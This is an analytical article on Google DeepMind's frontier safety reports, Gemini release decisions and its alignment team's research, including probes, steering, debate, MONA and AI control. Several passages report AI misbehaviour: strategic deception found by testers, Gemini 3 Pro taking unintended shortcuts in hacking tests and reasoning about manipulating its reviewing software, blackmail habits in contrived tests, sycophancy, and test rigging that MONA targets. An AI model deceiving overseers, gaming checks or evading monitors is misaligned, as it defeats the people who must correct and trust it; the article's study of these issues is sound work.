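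Shah's point about internal use supports testing a model before employees start using it widely, much more than it supports testing later. A separate problem is that when a company relies on its own previous results, outsiders have little chance to catch a mistake before the public gets the next model. In its 2025 report under the G7 code of conduct, Google wrote that it may use additional outside evaluators when it needs more evidence of how close a model is to a threshold, which leaves the choice to Google.

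Launching a model before testing is finished is less risky for Google than for a company that publishes its models' weights. Google can later withdraw Gemini or add a filter, though neither would undo an attack already carried out with the model's help.

Shah is probably right about minor updates to a recently tested model. He is less convincing about a new flagship that Google advertises as a large advance, and Google's current framework calls for tests before a new frontier model's first external release. His argument also doesn't justify the missing documents of March 2025. Google said it had already tested the model, so publishing the results wouldn't have meant rushing the tests.

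### Releases that Google delayed or restricted

In July 2026, Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while Google worked to improve its capabilities, particularly in coding. This is the longest publicly reported delay to a Gemini model, and it had nothing to do with safety. Google is evidently willing to hold back a flagship model for months when it isn't good enough to compete.

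The release of Gemini 4 Argon is the closest thing to a delay on safety grounds. On 30 September 2026 Google limited the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts so that hackers couldn't misuse it, and said it was giving the US government early access. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) quoted Kavukcuoglu as writing that releasing such capabilities safely required "a phased approach". Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google planned to expand access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. Paying subscribers began to get it on 13 October, Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*. This time Google published a safety account the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

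The restriction lasted 13 days. Google gave a safety reason for it but said from the start that the model was "rolling out soon", and companies also stage releases for commercial reasons. The stated danger was misuse by hackers rather than misalignment, and the reports don't identify who asked for the restriction. The restriction is decent evidence that safety concerns can change how Google releases a model, but weak evidence that alignment researchers can change it.

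OpenAI went further that month and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. There is no public record of Google doing the same with a Gemini model. Shah's team could still have influenced a launch without outsiders noticing, if it raised a problem early enough for Google to fix it without delaying the release.

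## The dispute over the Gemini 3 Pro safety report

Google published its severe-risk report on Gemini 3 Pro alongside the model in November 2025, so this time critics complained about the report's contents rather than a delay. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels and was acceptable to release.

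In *Gemini 3*, a long post that month on his AI blog, Zvi Mowshowitz called the report "highly frustrating to read" because Google withheld important information or made it hard to understand. He objected that readers had to take so much on trust, though he didn't think the model posed a severe risk and didn't call its release a mistake. About two weeks later, Wiblin put the main criticisms to Shah on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

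### What Google tested

Google DeepMind asked the model multiple-choice and open-ended questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts also tried to get its help with each stage of an attack and compared its answers with what they could find on the web. The answers were usually accurate but rarely new or detailed enough to help an attacker with few resources, except by saving time. Outside testers found much the same for chemical and biological weapons. The model saved time for people with technical training but gave others little help or even set them back.

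Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's cybersecurity abilities on 12 hard challenges, each covering a single skill such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The model solved 11, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. This result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed. Google then tried a newer set of 13 challenges that simulated whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that it was still below the critical level.

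Google counted a challenge toward Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 if the model solved it at least once in 75 attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt would have about a 53% chance of getting credit for it (1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 0.53). This is a sensible way to test for danger, since an attacker can also keep trying, but it doesn't measure how reliably the model succeeds. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro better tools than its predecessors had, which may explain part of the improvement.

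To test how well its models could manipulate people, Google recruited 610 participants online. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot, and others read flashcards with common arguments about it. Google measured how much their opinions changed and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. On most measures the chatbots had more effect than the flashcards, but Google found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

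Google tested the model's ability to do AI research with five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of engineering problems that take a person several hours. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of them, but its overall score was well below the alert threshold.

The misalignment tests measured whether the model could evade oversight. The model solved three of 11 challenges in situational awareness, which means working out and using facts about its own setup, and one of four in stealth. Outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts answered that a model so poor at stealth and situational awareness was very unlikely to cause severe harm. Mowshowitz objected that these abilities make a misaligned model more dangerous but aren't themselves misalignment. He thought Gemini 3 was already misaligned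 in ordinary use, for example by telling users what it predicted they would approve of. His objection is a good one, because Google's own tests in this area revealed very little about what the model was inclined to do.

Google also checked whether people could follow the model's chain of thought. It rated 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's answer. Mowshowitz pointed out that readable reasoning isn't necessarily the reasoning behind the answer. Google had already addressed this concern in the report, saying it computed nearly all training rewards without looking at the written thoughts, apart from a penalty for length. Training therefore did little to encourage misleading thoughts, which is a reason to expect honest reasoning but doesn't measure how honest it was.

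### Persuasion results without a baseline

Google published the manipulation results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of someone changing their mind after a chat with the odds after reading the flashcards. Mowshowitz complained that two of the ratios, 3.44 and 3.57, meant almost nothing without the underlying percentages. A ratio of 3.5 could mean that 1% of flashcard readers and about 3.4% of chatbot users changed their minds, or that 50% of readers and about 78% of chatbot users did, which would be far more worrying.

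He noted that an earlier paper, from which Google drew its method, had included the baseline figures. He assumed that Google didn't want people to know how persuasive the model was. Google also wrote that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, without saying how often either did.

Shah's team hadn't done this work, and he told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know it well. He thought the people responsible had chosen the graph they considered most important, without imagining how a hostile reader would see it. He was confident that nobody was trying to hide results, and he expected a fuller paper in 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) did publish a study of manipulation that March and described the study's evaluations as the foundation for Gemini 3 Pro's test, but it referred readers to the November report for more about that test.

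Shah is probably right about the motive, because Google also left out figures that would have made it look good. It called the rate of overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts from outside testers "low" without giving a number. It also printed some embarrassing excerpts from the model's reasoning, including one about whether it could manipulate the software reviewing its work. The omissions look more like habitual vagueness than a cover-up. Still, Shah's explanation doesn't help a reader who wants to know how persuasive the model is. Google must have had the baseline percentages, because nobody can calculate an odds ratio without them.

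Outside researchers soon showed why such figures matter. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would agree to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalization. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, with no attempt to bypass its safeguards, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied on extreme topics. This doesn't contradict Google's finding, because a model that agrees to persuade isn't necessarily persuasive. But the result would have surprised someone who had read only that overtly harmful answers were rare.

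### The shortcut and the second cyber test

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 cyber challenges, two of them through shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended. Google DeepMind's experts judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them the intended way, so they counted both. Mowshowitz wrote that the model had hacked the hacking tests, and that Google seemed not to notice that this was more troubling rather than less.

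Wiblin relayed this to Shah as a complaint that Google had treated the shortcuts as reassuring. Shah replied that Google had counted both challenges as successes, which made the model look more dangerous. He also disliked the word "hacking". He said the model had found another route through a complicated environment rather than editing the test to fake a pass, and that he would have taken that route himself without thinking of it as cheating.

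Shah's answer settles the question of scoring, but Mowshowitz's original point was partly about the model's behaviour. A system that takes unplanned routes to a goal may also do so when its developers care about the route. Google didn't describe the shortcuts, so outsiders can't tell how harmless they were. Still, Shah has the stronger argument, because finding an easier way in is much of the skill in a hacking test.

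His defence of the second cyber test is weaker. Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold on the old challenges, so Google relied on new ones to show that it was below the critical level. Mowshowitz complained that whenever a model passes the old test, Google cites a new one that it won't show anybody. This was a slight exaggeration, because Google described the new challenges and reported that the model completed none of the 13. But each challenge had several stages, and a model that failed at the last stage would get the same zero as one that failed at the first. The next version of a model that failed at the last stage might succeed, so a reader would want to know how far Gemini 3 Pro got.

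Shah said the test was unfinished. It was good enough to rule out the critical level, he said, but Google would probably change it and then have to spend a section of its next report explaining why the results weren't comparable. Wiblin replied that a cynic would find it convenient for a test to be good enough to clear the model but not good enough to publish. Shah said useful detail would require at least the rigour of an academic paper, which takes much longer to prepare.

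A company can reasonably rely on a test before it is ready for publication, so Shah's explanation accounts for the missing paper. It doesn't explain why the report left out how far the model got in the 13 attacks, which Google could have covered in a sentence. Google handled similar changes briefly elsewhere in the report. It retired several older cyber tests in a footnote, and it warned in a short appendix that new tools and larger budgets made scores hard to compare between models.

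### The weapons threshold

An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold for weapons. Google DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level, then decided after more analysis that it hadn't. On 22 September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new version of the framework with a revised method of assessing risk. Under that version, which Google called better calibrated to real-world harm, Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold.

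Mowshowitz drew attention to this sequence. He thought Google was now relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up in a laboratory, and had no good plan for noticing when a model acquired it. Wiblin put to Shah the broader criticism that companies seem to raise the threshold for what counts as dangerous about as fast as their models improve.

Shah said Google had substantially improved its threat analysis and made its tests more rigorous. He argued that as models get better, developers can see more clearly which abilities they need to examine. He conceded that this is hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts from the outside, which he called "a bit unfortunate".

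Google could have made the change easier to assess by judging Gemini 3 Pro against both the old standard and the new one. It didn't say whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. The model may well have, since it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a set about virology. The change had little immediate effect because Google kept its weapons safeguards in place as a precaution. But Google revised the standard two months before the launch, so it should have expected people to ask for the result under the old one as well.

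### Two ideas of what a safety report is for

Shah told 80,000 Hours that he values a frontier safety report mainly as a formal statement that Google has judged a model safe to release. He cares less about whether it lets outsiders check the work, and would rather leave that to independent auditors who can read the test questions and see how Google graded the answers. He said people can learn very little from a score of 10 out of 12 on some hacking challenges by itself.

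He also uses the report as a "megaphone" for messages that benefit from carrying the company's name. The section on legible reasoning was there because he wanted to draw attention to the subject. His team got a concern about future models into the documents for a flagship launch, which is modest evidence of its standing. But he was unfamiliar with the persuasion results, so the team clearly didn't control the whole report.

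Critics like Mowshowitz want a report that would expose Google if a model were dangerous. Most of them think the current models are safe enough to release, but they want that kind of report now. Wiblin explained that outsiders can't see how Google will behave with a dangerous model, so they look at how open it is today.

Shah replied that he gets two kinds of requests from people worried about AI. Some would make AI safer, and he thinks companies deserve criticism for ignoring them. His examples included testing for misuse and misalignment, reporting the results to governments, and researching problems that future models might cause. He said he would refuse the others, in which people ask the company to "pay costs to signal allegiance" to those concerned about existential risk. He feared that companies would learn to advertise effort, for instance by boasting that they had spent 1,000 hours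 examining a model when staff had ignored the findings. He also said that the more a company had to perform in this way, the less candid he could be about what he thought mattered.

He also doubted that many people used the details they asked for. When policy specialists told him they valued the descriptions of tests in Google's reports, he asked whether they had read the papers that explained those tests more fully. They usually hadn't heard of the papers.

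Most of the disclosure Mowshowitz wanted could make a model safer whether or not it signaled anything, so the worry about empty displays of effort, though reasonable, doesn't apply to it. The persuasion percentages already existed and would have taken up a few lines. Publishing them could have revealed a mistake or an unsupported conclusion while Google still had time to correct it. Testers who know that outsiders will examine their results also have a better argument for more time when a colleague wants to launch.

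Shah's preferred alternatives don't remove the need for it either. He praised AI Lab Watch's author for reading all the model cards and frontier safety reports to see exactly what companies had done, but the quality of such a scorecard is limited by the quality of the reports. Auditors could do more, but Google was a long way from giving them the role he described. It used outside testers in every risk area for Gemini 3 Pro, but summarized their findings itself and didn't name them, despite the lawmakers' request that August. The following April, the GovAI reviewer wrote in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google still relied on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

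Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety web page that the reports contain the "full results" of its evaluations, which is closer to what the critics want. Even as a formal record of a decision, the Gemini 3 Pro report is incomplete. Google wrote that the launch had gone through its "internal decision making processes" but didn't say who approved it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had at least named a council.

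Shah admitted that Google hadn't written the report mainly for outsiders to check. That admission makes his account of the report's purpose believable, but it also gives outsiders a good reason to keep asking for more.

### Later reports

Google published less about its next flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) that the company had run its framework tests on the model but released only a quick summary. Google reported better results than Gemini 3 Pro's on AI research and misalignment but gave no details. It judged the model too inconsistent to reach a critical level. After the framework's April 2026 update, Google's frontier safety page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

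In October 2026 Google published a report of more than 90 pages on Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 25 for Gemini 3 Pro. It spent about 11 pages assessing whether the model had reached the critical level for manipulation, a subject that had taken up about three pages in total the year before. Google also included sections on how well its safeguards covered dangerous requests and resisted attempts to get around them. Mowshowitz had complained in 2025 that Google tested such protections without sharing the results. A new alignment assessment looked at whether the model cheated or overstepped its instructions, which comes closer to testing for misalignment than the stealth challenges did.

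These additions respond to several of the complaints from 2025, though a longer report isn't necessarily easier to check. Google may have been answering its critics, or its tests may have matured as Shah expected. Google also had more to explain, because the model's hacking ability had led it to restrict the first release. It produced the report within about a month of that release. In December 2025, Shah had agreed with Wiblin that putting a paper's worth of detail into a report on a launch schedule was impractical.

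## Getting safety changes into Gemini's training

A sound safety idea that everyone at Google DeepMind likes may still never reach Gemini because, according to Shah, a single model has to meet a hundred or so requirements. If a team adds examples that teach the model to ask before it deletes a file, the model might also start asking permission for trivial things, or its Japanese might get worse. The team would have to find these side effects by testing, then fix them without making anything else worse.

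Shah advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic. He told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind does care, but is too busy to make more than a few safety changes at a time. A proposal probably won't be adopted unless it spells out exactly what the engineers should do and why the change won't hurt their other priorities.

Side effects make each safety change difficult, but they don't explain why Google makes only a few of them. Work on Gemini's coding has side effects too, and Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro for months while it improved the model's coding. Google chooses how much effort to put into each requirement.

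### What is easy to add

In Shah's experience, datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors are the easy things to add. Metrics and evaluations don't change the model, and a monitor can run beside it and alert somebody. A dataset changes the weights, but engineers can add it to post-training without redesigning anything. But sometimes a new dataset makes the model worse at something unrelated, and they can't use it. Shah said he would find a dataset fairly compelling if it improved a measure of a real problem and didn't worsen three other obvious measures.

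Methods are harder to add if they use a lot of computing or make users wait for an answer. Shah also warned against methods that cross team boundaries, such as one that reads the model's internal activity and connects it to changes in the software around the model. He advised outside researchers to start with the simplest method and try hard to make it work. In his more cynical moments, he thinks academia rewards complicated methods that look good because researchers compared them with badly tuned simple ones.

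None of this helps if the company doesn't consider the problem important. Outsiders used to cite jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) as proof that AI companies couldn't align their models. Shah replied that Google DeepMind "hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks" because it didn't think its models could yet help anyone do serious damage. It started trying once they looked capable enough, so an outsider who assumed the company didn't care about jailbreaks would have been right until then.

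### The safety scores that fell

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a well-documented case of conflicting requirements. Google trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely and to refuse fewer harmless requests. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), updated that June for the general release, compares the model with Gemini 2.0 Flash on automated tests. The figures are changes in percentage points, and an increase is worse for violations but better for instruction following.

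| Measure | April preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Policy violations, prompts with images | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Policy violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

Google's staff read the answers the tests had flagged and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious", and that the genuine ones mostly came from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative work such as historical fiction. Evaluators outside the development team found about the same level of content safety as in 2.0 Flash. As with 2.5 Pro, the Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decision.

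If Google's interpretation is right, the tradeoff may have been worthwhile, since a novelist has legitimate reasons to want a hateful character. But Google evaluated its own model, and it didn't give the underlying violation rates or the number of answers its staff read. The change between the two versions is more troubling. The preview's scores had already drawn criticism, including in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, yet Google still released a final version whose increase in text violations was twice as large. It may have tried to fix the problem and failed, or it may have thought there wasn't much to fix.

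The regression shows that Google will accept worse scores on these tests in exchange for a more useful product, at least when its own reviewers find the violations mild. It is weaker evidence about alignment research, because the tests count content policy violations, and doing what the user asks is part of what alignment researchers want from a model.

Google later reversed some of the increase in violations. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a text violation rate 3.1 points lower than for 2.5 Flash, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Google DeepMind) reports a further drop of 3.9 points from 3 Flash. Combined with the earlier 8.7-point increase from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, these drops would leave 3.5 Flash 1.7 points worse than 2.0 Flash. That total is only a rough guide, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns against comparing results across cards.

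### The stage of training that matters most

Anyone who wants to change the weights has to choose a stage of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), engineers train the model to imitate good answers to sample prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. Google uses both for safety. For each stage, its staff collect prompts designed to provoke harmful behavior, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on those models.

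The interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tested how much the training stages after SFT add. They took pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only SFT with Gemini's own data mixture, and compared them with the released models. The tests covered unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, choices in alignment dilemmas, and cheating on a task to make a program run faster. The researchers also looked for bad behavior on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users.

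Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* presents the scores as charts and calls them "remarkably similar". Most of Gemini's safety behavior therefore seems to be in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This surprised the researchers, who warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives exact figures for OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. In the version built to follow instructions, the share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 39.0% before post-training to 3.0% after SFT, and ended at 3.9%. In the version built to reason at length, it fell to 8.9% after SFT and ended at 7.6%. On a second benchmark, the later stages made both versions somewhat worse. OLMo 3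 is a different and much smaller system, but the pattern is the same.

Readers of Google DeepMind's post proposed a less flattering explanation: the company may be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows only that the later stages changed little, and better training at those stages might have changed more. Another reader pointed out that the experiment also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pre-training. Under either explanation, SFT is a sensible place to start, and the researchers said they planned to intervene there.

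SFT runs on datasets, which are easy to add. But the same researchers found that deleting the examples that teach a model a bad habit is a surprisingly poor way to remove it. Existing models, known as teachers, write many of the answers used in SFT, and the new model can pick up their habits.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* studied two habits that a model can pick up in training: doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's dataset. The resulting model showed both habits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely didn't when it learned from OLMo's original answers, which other companies' models had written.

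The researchers then looked at the 734 of the 10,000 prompts whose answers mentioned a date and the 540 whose answers involved role-play. The new model doubted the date when Gemini wrote the answers to the date prompts and OLMo's teachers wrote the rest, but not when the two were swapped. The role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. But when the researchers deleted these prompts instead of replacing the answers, the habits stayed almost as strong.

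Google DeepMind doesn't know why a habit can persist after the examples that show it are removed. Milder traces of the habit may remain in the other examples, or the model may infer from them what sort of assistant it is supposed to be and fill in the missing traits. In practice, this suggests replacing bad examples with good ones from a teacher model that lacks the habit. Datasets are easy to change, but the results are hard to predict even with 10,000 prompts and two habits to watch, and Gemini's real training involves far more of both.

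### Probes that reached users

Researchers can avoid many of these side effects by leaving the model's weights unchanged. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues aimed to catch people asking for help with cyberattacks.

Having a second language model read every request may double the cost if that model is as capable as the first. A probe is much cheaper because it classifies the prompt using numbers that Gemini has already computed. Gemini produces a long list of these numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it reads the prompt.

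Existing probes failed on long prompts. The simplest kind scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose harmful tokens score 1 and the rest score 0. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 500 gives an average of 0.2. If someone puts the same request in front of 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to about 0.0001. In tests with prompts of roughly that length, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks. A more advanced design, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88%.

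Kramár and colleagues fixed this by having the probe average over stretches of ten tokens and report the highest average, so that harmless text elsewhere couldn't dilute the score. Their chosen design, trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long, harmless prompts. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

When the researchers set the probe's threshold, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. The chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. At those rates, if 100 prompts in a million were attacks, it would catch about 91 of them and raise roughly 7,000 false alarms, so blocking every flagged prompt would mostly block ordinary requests. The researchers therefore had the probe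 decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide.

The paper sometimes describes its probes as better than language models, which is a little generous. In its main results, the chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The probe did worst on attacks that another model had disguised as stories, missing 42% of them, twice as many as Flash.

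Kramár and colleagues wrote that their findings had informed Google's deployment of probes against cyberattacks in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. This is probably the clearest public case of ASAT's research reaching the product, because the paper names both the method and the model, though it doesn't establish that Google installed this exact design. The probes address misuse rather than misalignment, and they don't change how Gemini itself behaves. They also need the kind of work across teams that Shah warned about, but Google did that work for a threat it could already foresee.

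### Steering vectors that stopped helping

Activation steering also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Engineers add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations at one layer. Alignment researchers at Google DeepMind tried this on Gemini 1.5 with a method called BiDPO, training the vector so that adding it made true answers more likely and subtracting it made false ones more likely.

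Mark Kurzeja and a coauthor reported that steering the model with a vector initially raised scores by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, with little loss of general ability. In one comparison, the vector added 16 points, and putting the same 256 practice questions in the prompt added four. A team elsewhere in the company tried the steered model and strongly preferred it.

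Google then updated Gemini 1.5, and the new version was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. Steering now reached 92.6% on the benchmark, but putting the 256 questions in the prompt reached 95%, and the team that had liked the steered model changed its mind. The researchers also found that an apparent improvement on a second benchmark came from reversed answer labels. They ended the project, and Kurzeja's coauthor called the result "largely negative".

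The researchers had an interested customer and lost it because a simpler method became better, not because of office politics. This supports Shah's advice to try the obvious thing first. It also shows a risk of working on a product that changes as often as Gemini, since a method can be worth using on one version and pointless on the next.

### Deep Alignment and the need for implementers

For years ASAT mostly avoided problems that were priorities for the current Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and the team thought they were a poor guide to future risks. By July 2026 it had set up a group, Deep Alignment, to do some of this work. The group looks for projects whose results should carry over to later systems, then works with Gemini teams to get them into production. Shah and Farquhar listed the two SFT studies among the group's published work, along with research on instilling good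 traits by training models on synthetic documents.

They gave several reasons for the change. They think progress on today's models could transfer directly to the models that will greatly speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. Early choices may also be hard to reverse, so the habits Gemini acquires now could matter. If AI soon starts driving its own development, a near-future Gemini model will be doing it, and Google will need to have aligned that model.

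The last reason is mostly insurance. Shah told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that AI systems might take a decade to match human AI researchers. He also said that success in aligning current models wasn't much evidence about the problems that originally worried him, because people can still follow what today's models are doing. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that progress will transfer, unless the claim covers only the next few generations. Shah and Farquhar seem to have meant roughly that, since they wrote about models that speed up research, not superhuman ones. Deep Alignment therefore makes most sense for someone who expects those nearer models to help solve the later problems.

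Another benefit of working on Gemini, which they didn't list, is that product teams are more likely to listen to colleagues who have solved a problem for them. The danger is that urgent product work will crowd out projects that would generalize, as ASAT used to fear.

The change also affects whom the team wants to hire. Shah said that over the previous year or two it had come to need people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" more than people looking for the ideal method and a good paper. Software engineering now matters more relative to machine learning research, though someone still has to design the tests that show whether a change worked. The probes show how much labor is involved. The paper on them has seven authors, who thanked 15 other people by name for adding probes to the production system.

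Deep Alignment has a shorter public record. Shah and Farquhar wrote that their tools for showing how two versions of a model differ had already helped several of the group's projects, but they didn't name any change to Gemini's weights that had come from the group.

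## The change in research priorities, from 2024 to 2026

Deep Alignment was part of a larger change in ASAT's research, which the team has described at length twice. In August 2024, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) named three "big bets": amplified oversight, frontier safety and mechanistic interpretability. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team was "fully in the midgame" and concentrated more on getting its work into production.

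### The two agendas

Amplified oversight, the team's name for what others call scalable oversight, was still a research area in 2026, but the team had published little of its recent work there. Frontier safety, the work on dangerous capabilities, had grown and spread across Google. Interpretability continued with much more modest aims.

Monitoring grew the most. In 2024 it was one of several things the team would need to invest in later. By 2026 it came first among the research areas, under "agent control". ASAT and Google's security teams had built monitors into AI agents that the company uses internally, and ASAT had studied when a model's written reasoning is worth monitoring.

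The team had also begun evaluating alignment directly. In a honeypot evaluation, researchers recreate a real situation from a model's deployment and give the model a chance to sabotage something, a chance that a well-behaved model almost certainly wouldn't take. Shah and Farquhar doubt that this would catch a very competent schemer, but it might catch an early one. They also built Gram, a tool that automates the search for sabotage.

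By August 2024, the team had stopped investing in research on why neural networks learn as they do. It had a good explanation of "grokking", in which a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly starts to handle new ones much better, but the explanation had mostly not helped with safety. A smaller program on the causes of agents' behavior continued, and by 2026 its researchers had proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world.

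ASAT's papers became a less complete record of its work over these two years. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team had not published its recent debate experiments or most of its work on protections.

### The plan for AGI

In 2024, Shah and colleagues admitted that their three bets didn't necessarily amount to a systematic way of addressing risk. Even perfect oversight during training might produce a model that behaves badly in situations unlike any it was trained on. They were working on a plan to cover such gaps, which they published in 2025 as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

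About 30 staff members signed the paper, which treats AGI by 2030 as plausible. Shah told 80,000 Hours that its most important choices came from assuming "approximate continuity", meaning that AI improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and labor. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI systems supplied the labor. The team therefore prepares for problems three months to five years away rather than trying to solve every problem of superintelligence in advance, which Shah thinks would be "sheer hubris".

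Shah said that if the team isn't ready for a problem in time, the response might be to slow down or pause development, or to talk to governments. This is the weak point of the plan, because ASAT can only recommend a pause. A team that expects to deal with problems as they appear depends more on its company's willingness to stop than one that has solved them beforehand.

The plan also treats an AI system inside Google as a possibly hostile insider. Shah said an agent could have its own identity and fewer permissions than the employee it works for. It would have to request each further permission and explain why it needed it, which would give investigators evidence if it had lied. He said the team's thinking on this had developed since the paper, and the team later published a separate roadmap for AI control. In July 2026 Farquhar and Shah wrote that the approach had changed little in outline,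 and that they expected safety to depend on control measures "in the near future".

### Debate and the other work on oversight

The original version of debate was attractive in theory because a judge with limited time could correctly settle any problem in a very large class, known as PSPACE, by listening to two perfect debaters. But real AI systems aren't perfect debaters. A dishonest one can make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, breaking an easy question into many hard pieces so that its opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it.

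ASAT's later answer was prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives a probability for each of the dishonest debater's claims and doesn't have to pick one to attack. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but its own obfuscation prevents it from knowing which one is.

The experiments were less encouraging. By August 2024 the team had tried debate with models that weren't specially trained for it. When the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't, debate worked significantly worse than giving the judge the information, although theory suggested it should do about as well. When everyone had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. Debate can work on superhuman systems only if stronger debaters make judges more accurate, and the team found only limited evidence that they do.

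Shah and colleagues thought the debaters argued well but the judges were bad, so they planned to train better judges before training the debaters. Two years later, debate experiments took up most of the effort in amplified oversight, but the team still hadn't published the results. An outsider can't tell whether the experiments went badly or were just slow.

The team published a study of people checking facts with AI help. Evidence the AI found helped them a lot, but also seeing its reasoning and confidence could lead them to trust it too much and become less accurate.

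It also published a method called MONA, meant to remove a model's incentive to cheat when nobody could detect it. Suppose a model writes tests and then code that has to pass them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforces the way it wrote the tests, so it can learn to write easy ones. With MONA, an overseer rewards the tests according to how useful they look at the time, and nothing that happens later affects that reward, so the model gains nothing by rigging them. But it also gains nothing from a good plan whose value the overseer can't see. Shah accepts this drawback and hopes to reduce it by having the model explain its plans.

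### The investment in sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research changed the most sharply. In 2024, researchers usually thought that each number a language model computes as it reads played a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a list of these numbers into a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then approximates the original from it. Researchers hoped that each entry in the longer list, called a latent, would represent one concept that a person could recognize.

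Training balances two aims. In a typical version, the network tries to minimize

error in rebuilding the list + λ × number of active latents,

where λ is a constant that the researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a less accurate copy.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It designed two new kinds that reconstructed a model's activations more accurately for a given number of active latents. It also released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These models were small enough for academics to run fairly easily, but large enough to show interesting behavior.

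Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare an autoencoder's latents with, so researchers could not tell whether a more accurate reconstruction meant that the autoencoder had found more of those concepts.

### The negative results of March 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, even when the requests came with an unfamiliar jailbreak. They expected autoencoders to suit this task because a classifier that relied on a few clear concepts should be harder to mislead than one that could use any pattern in its training data.

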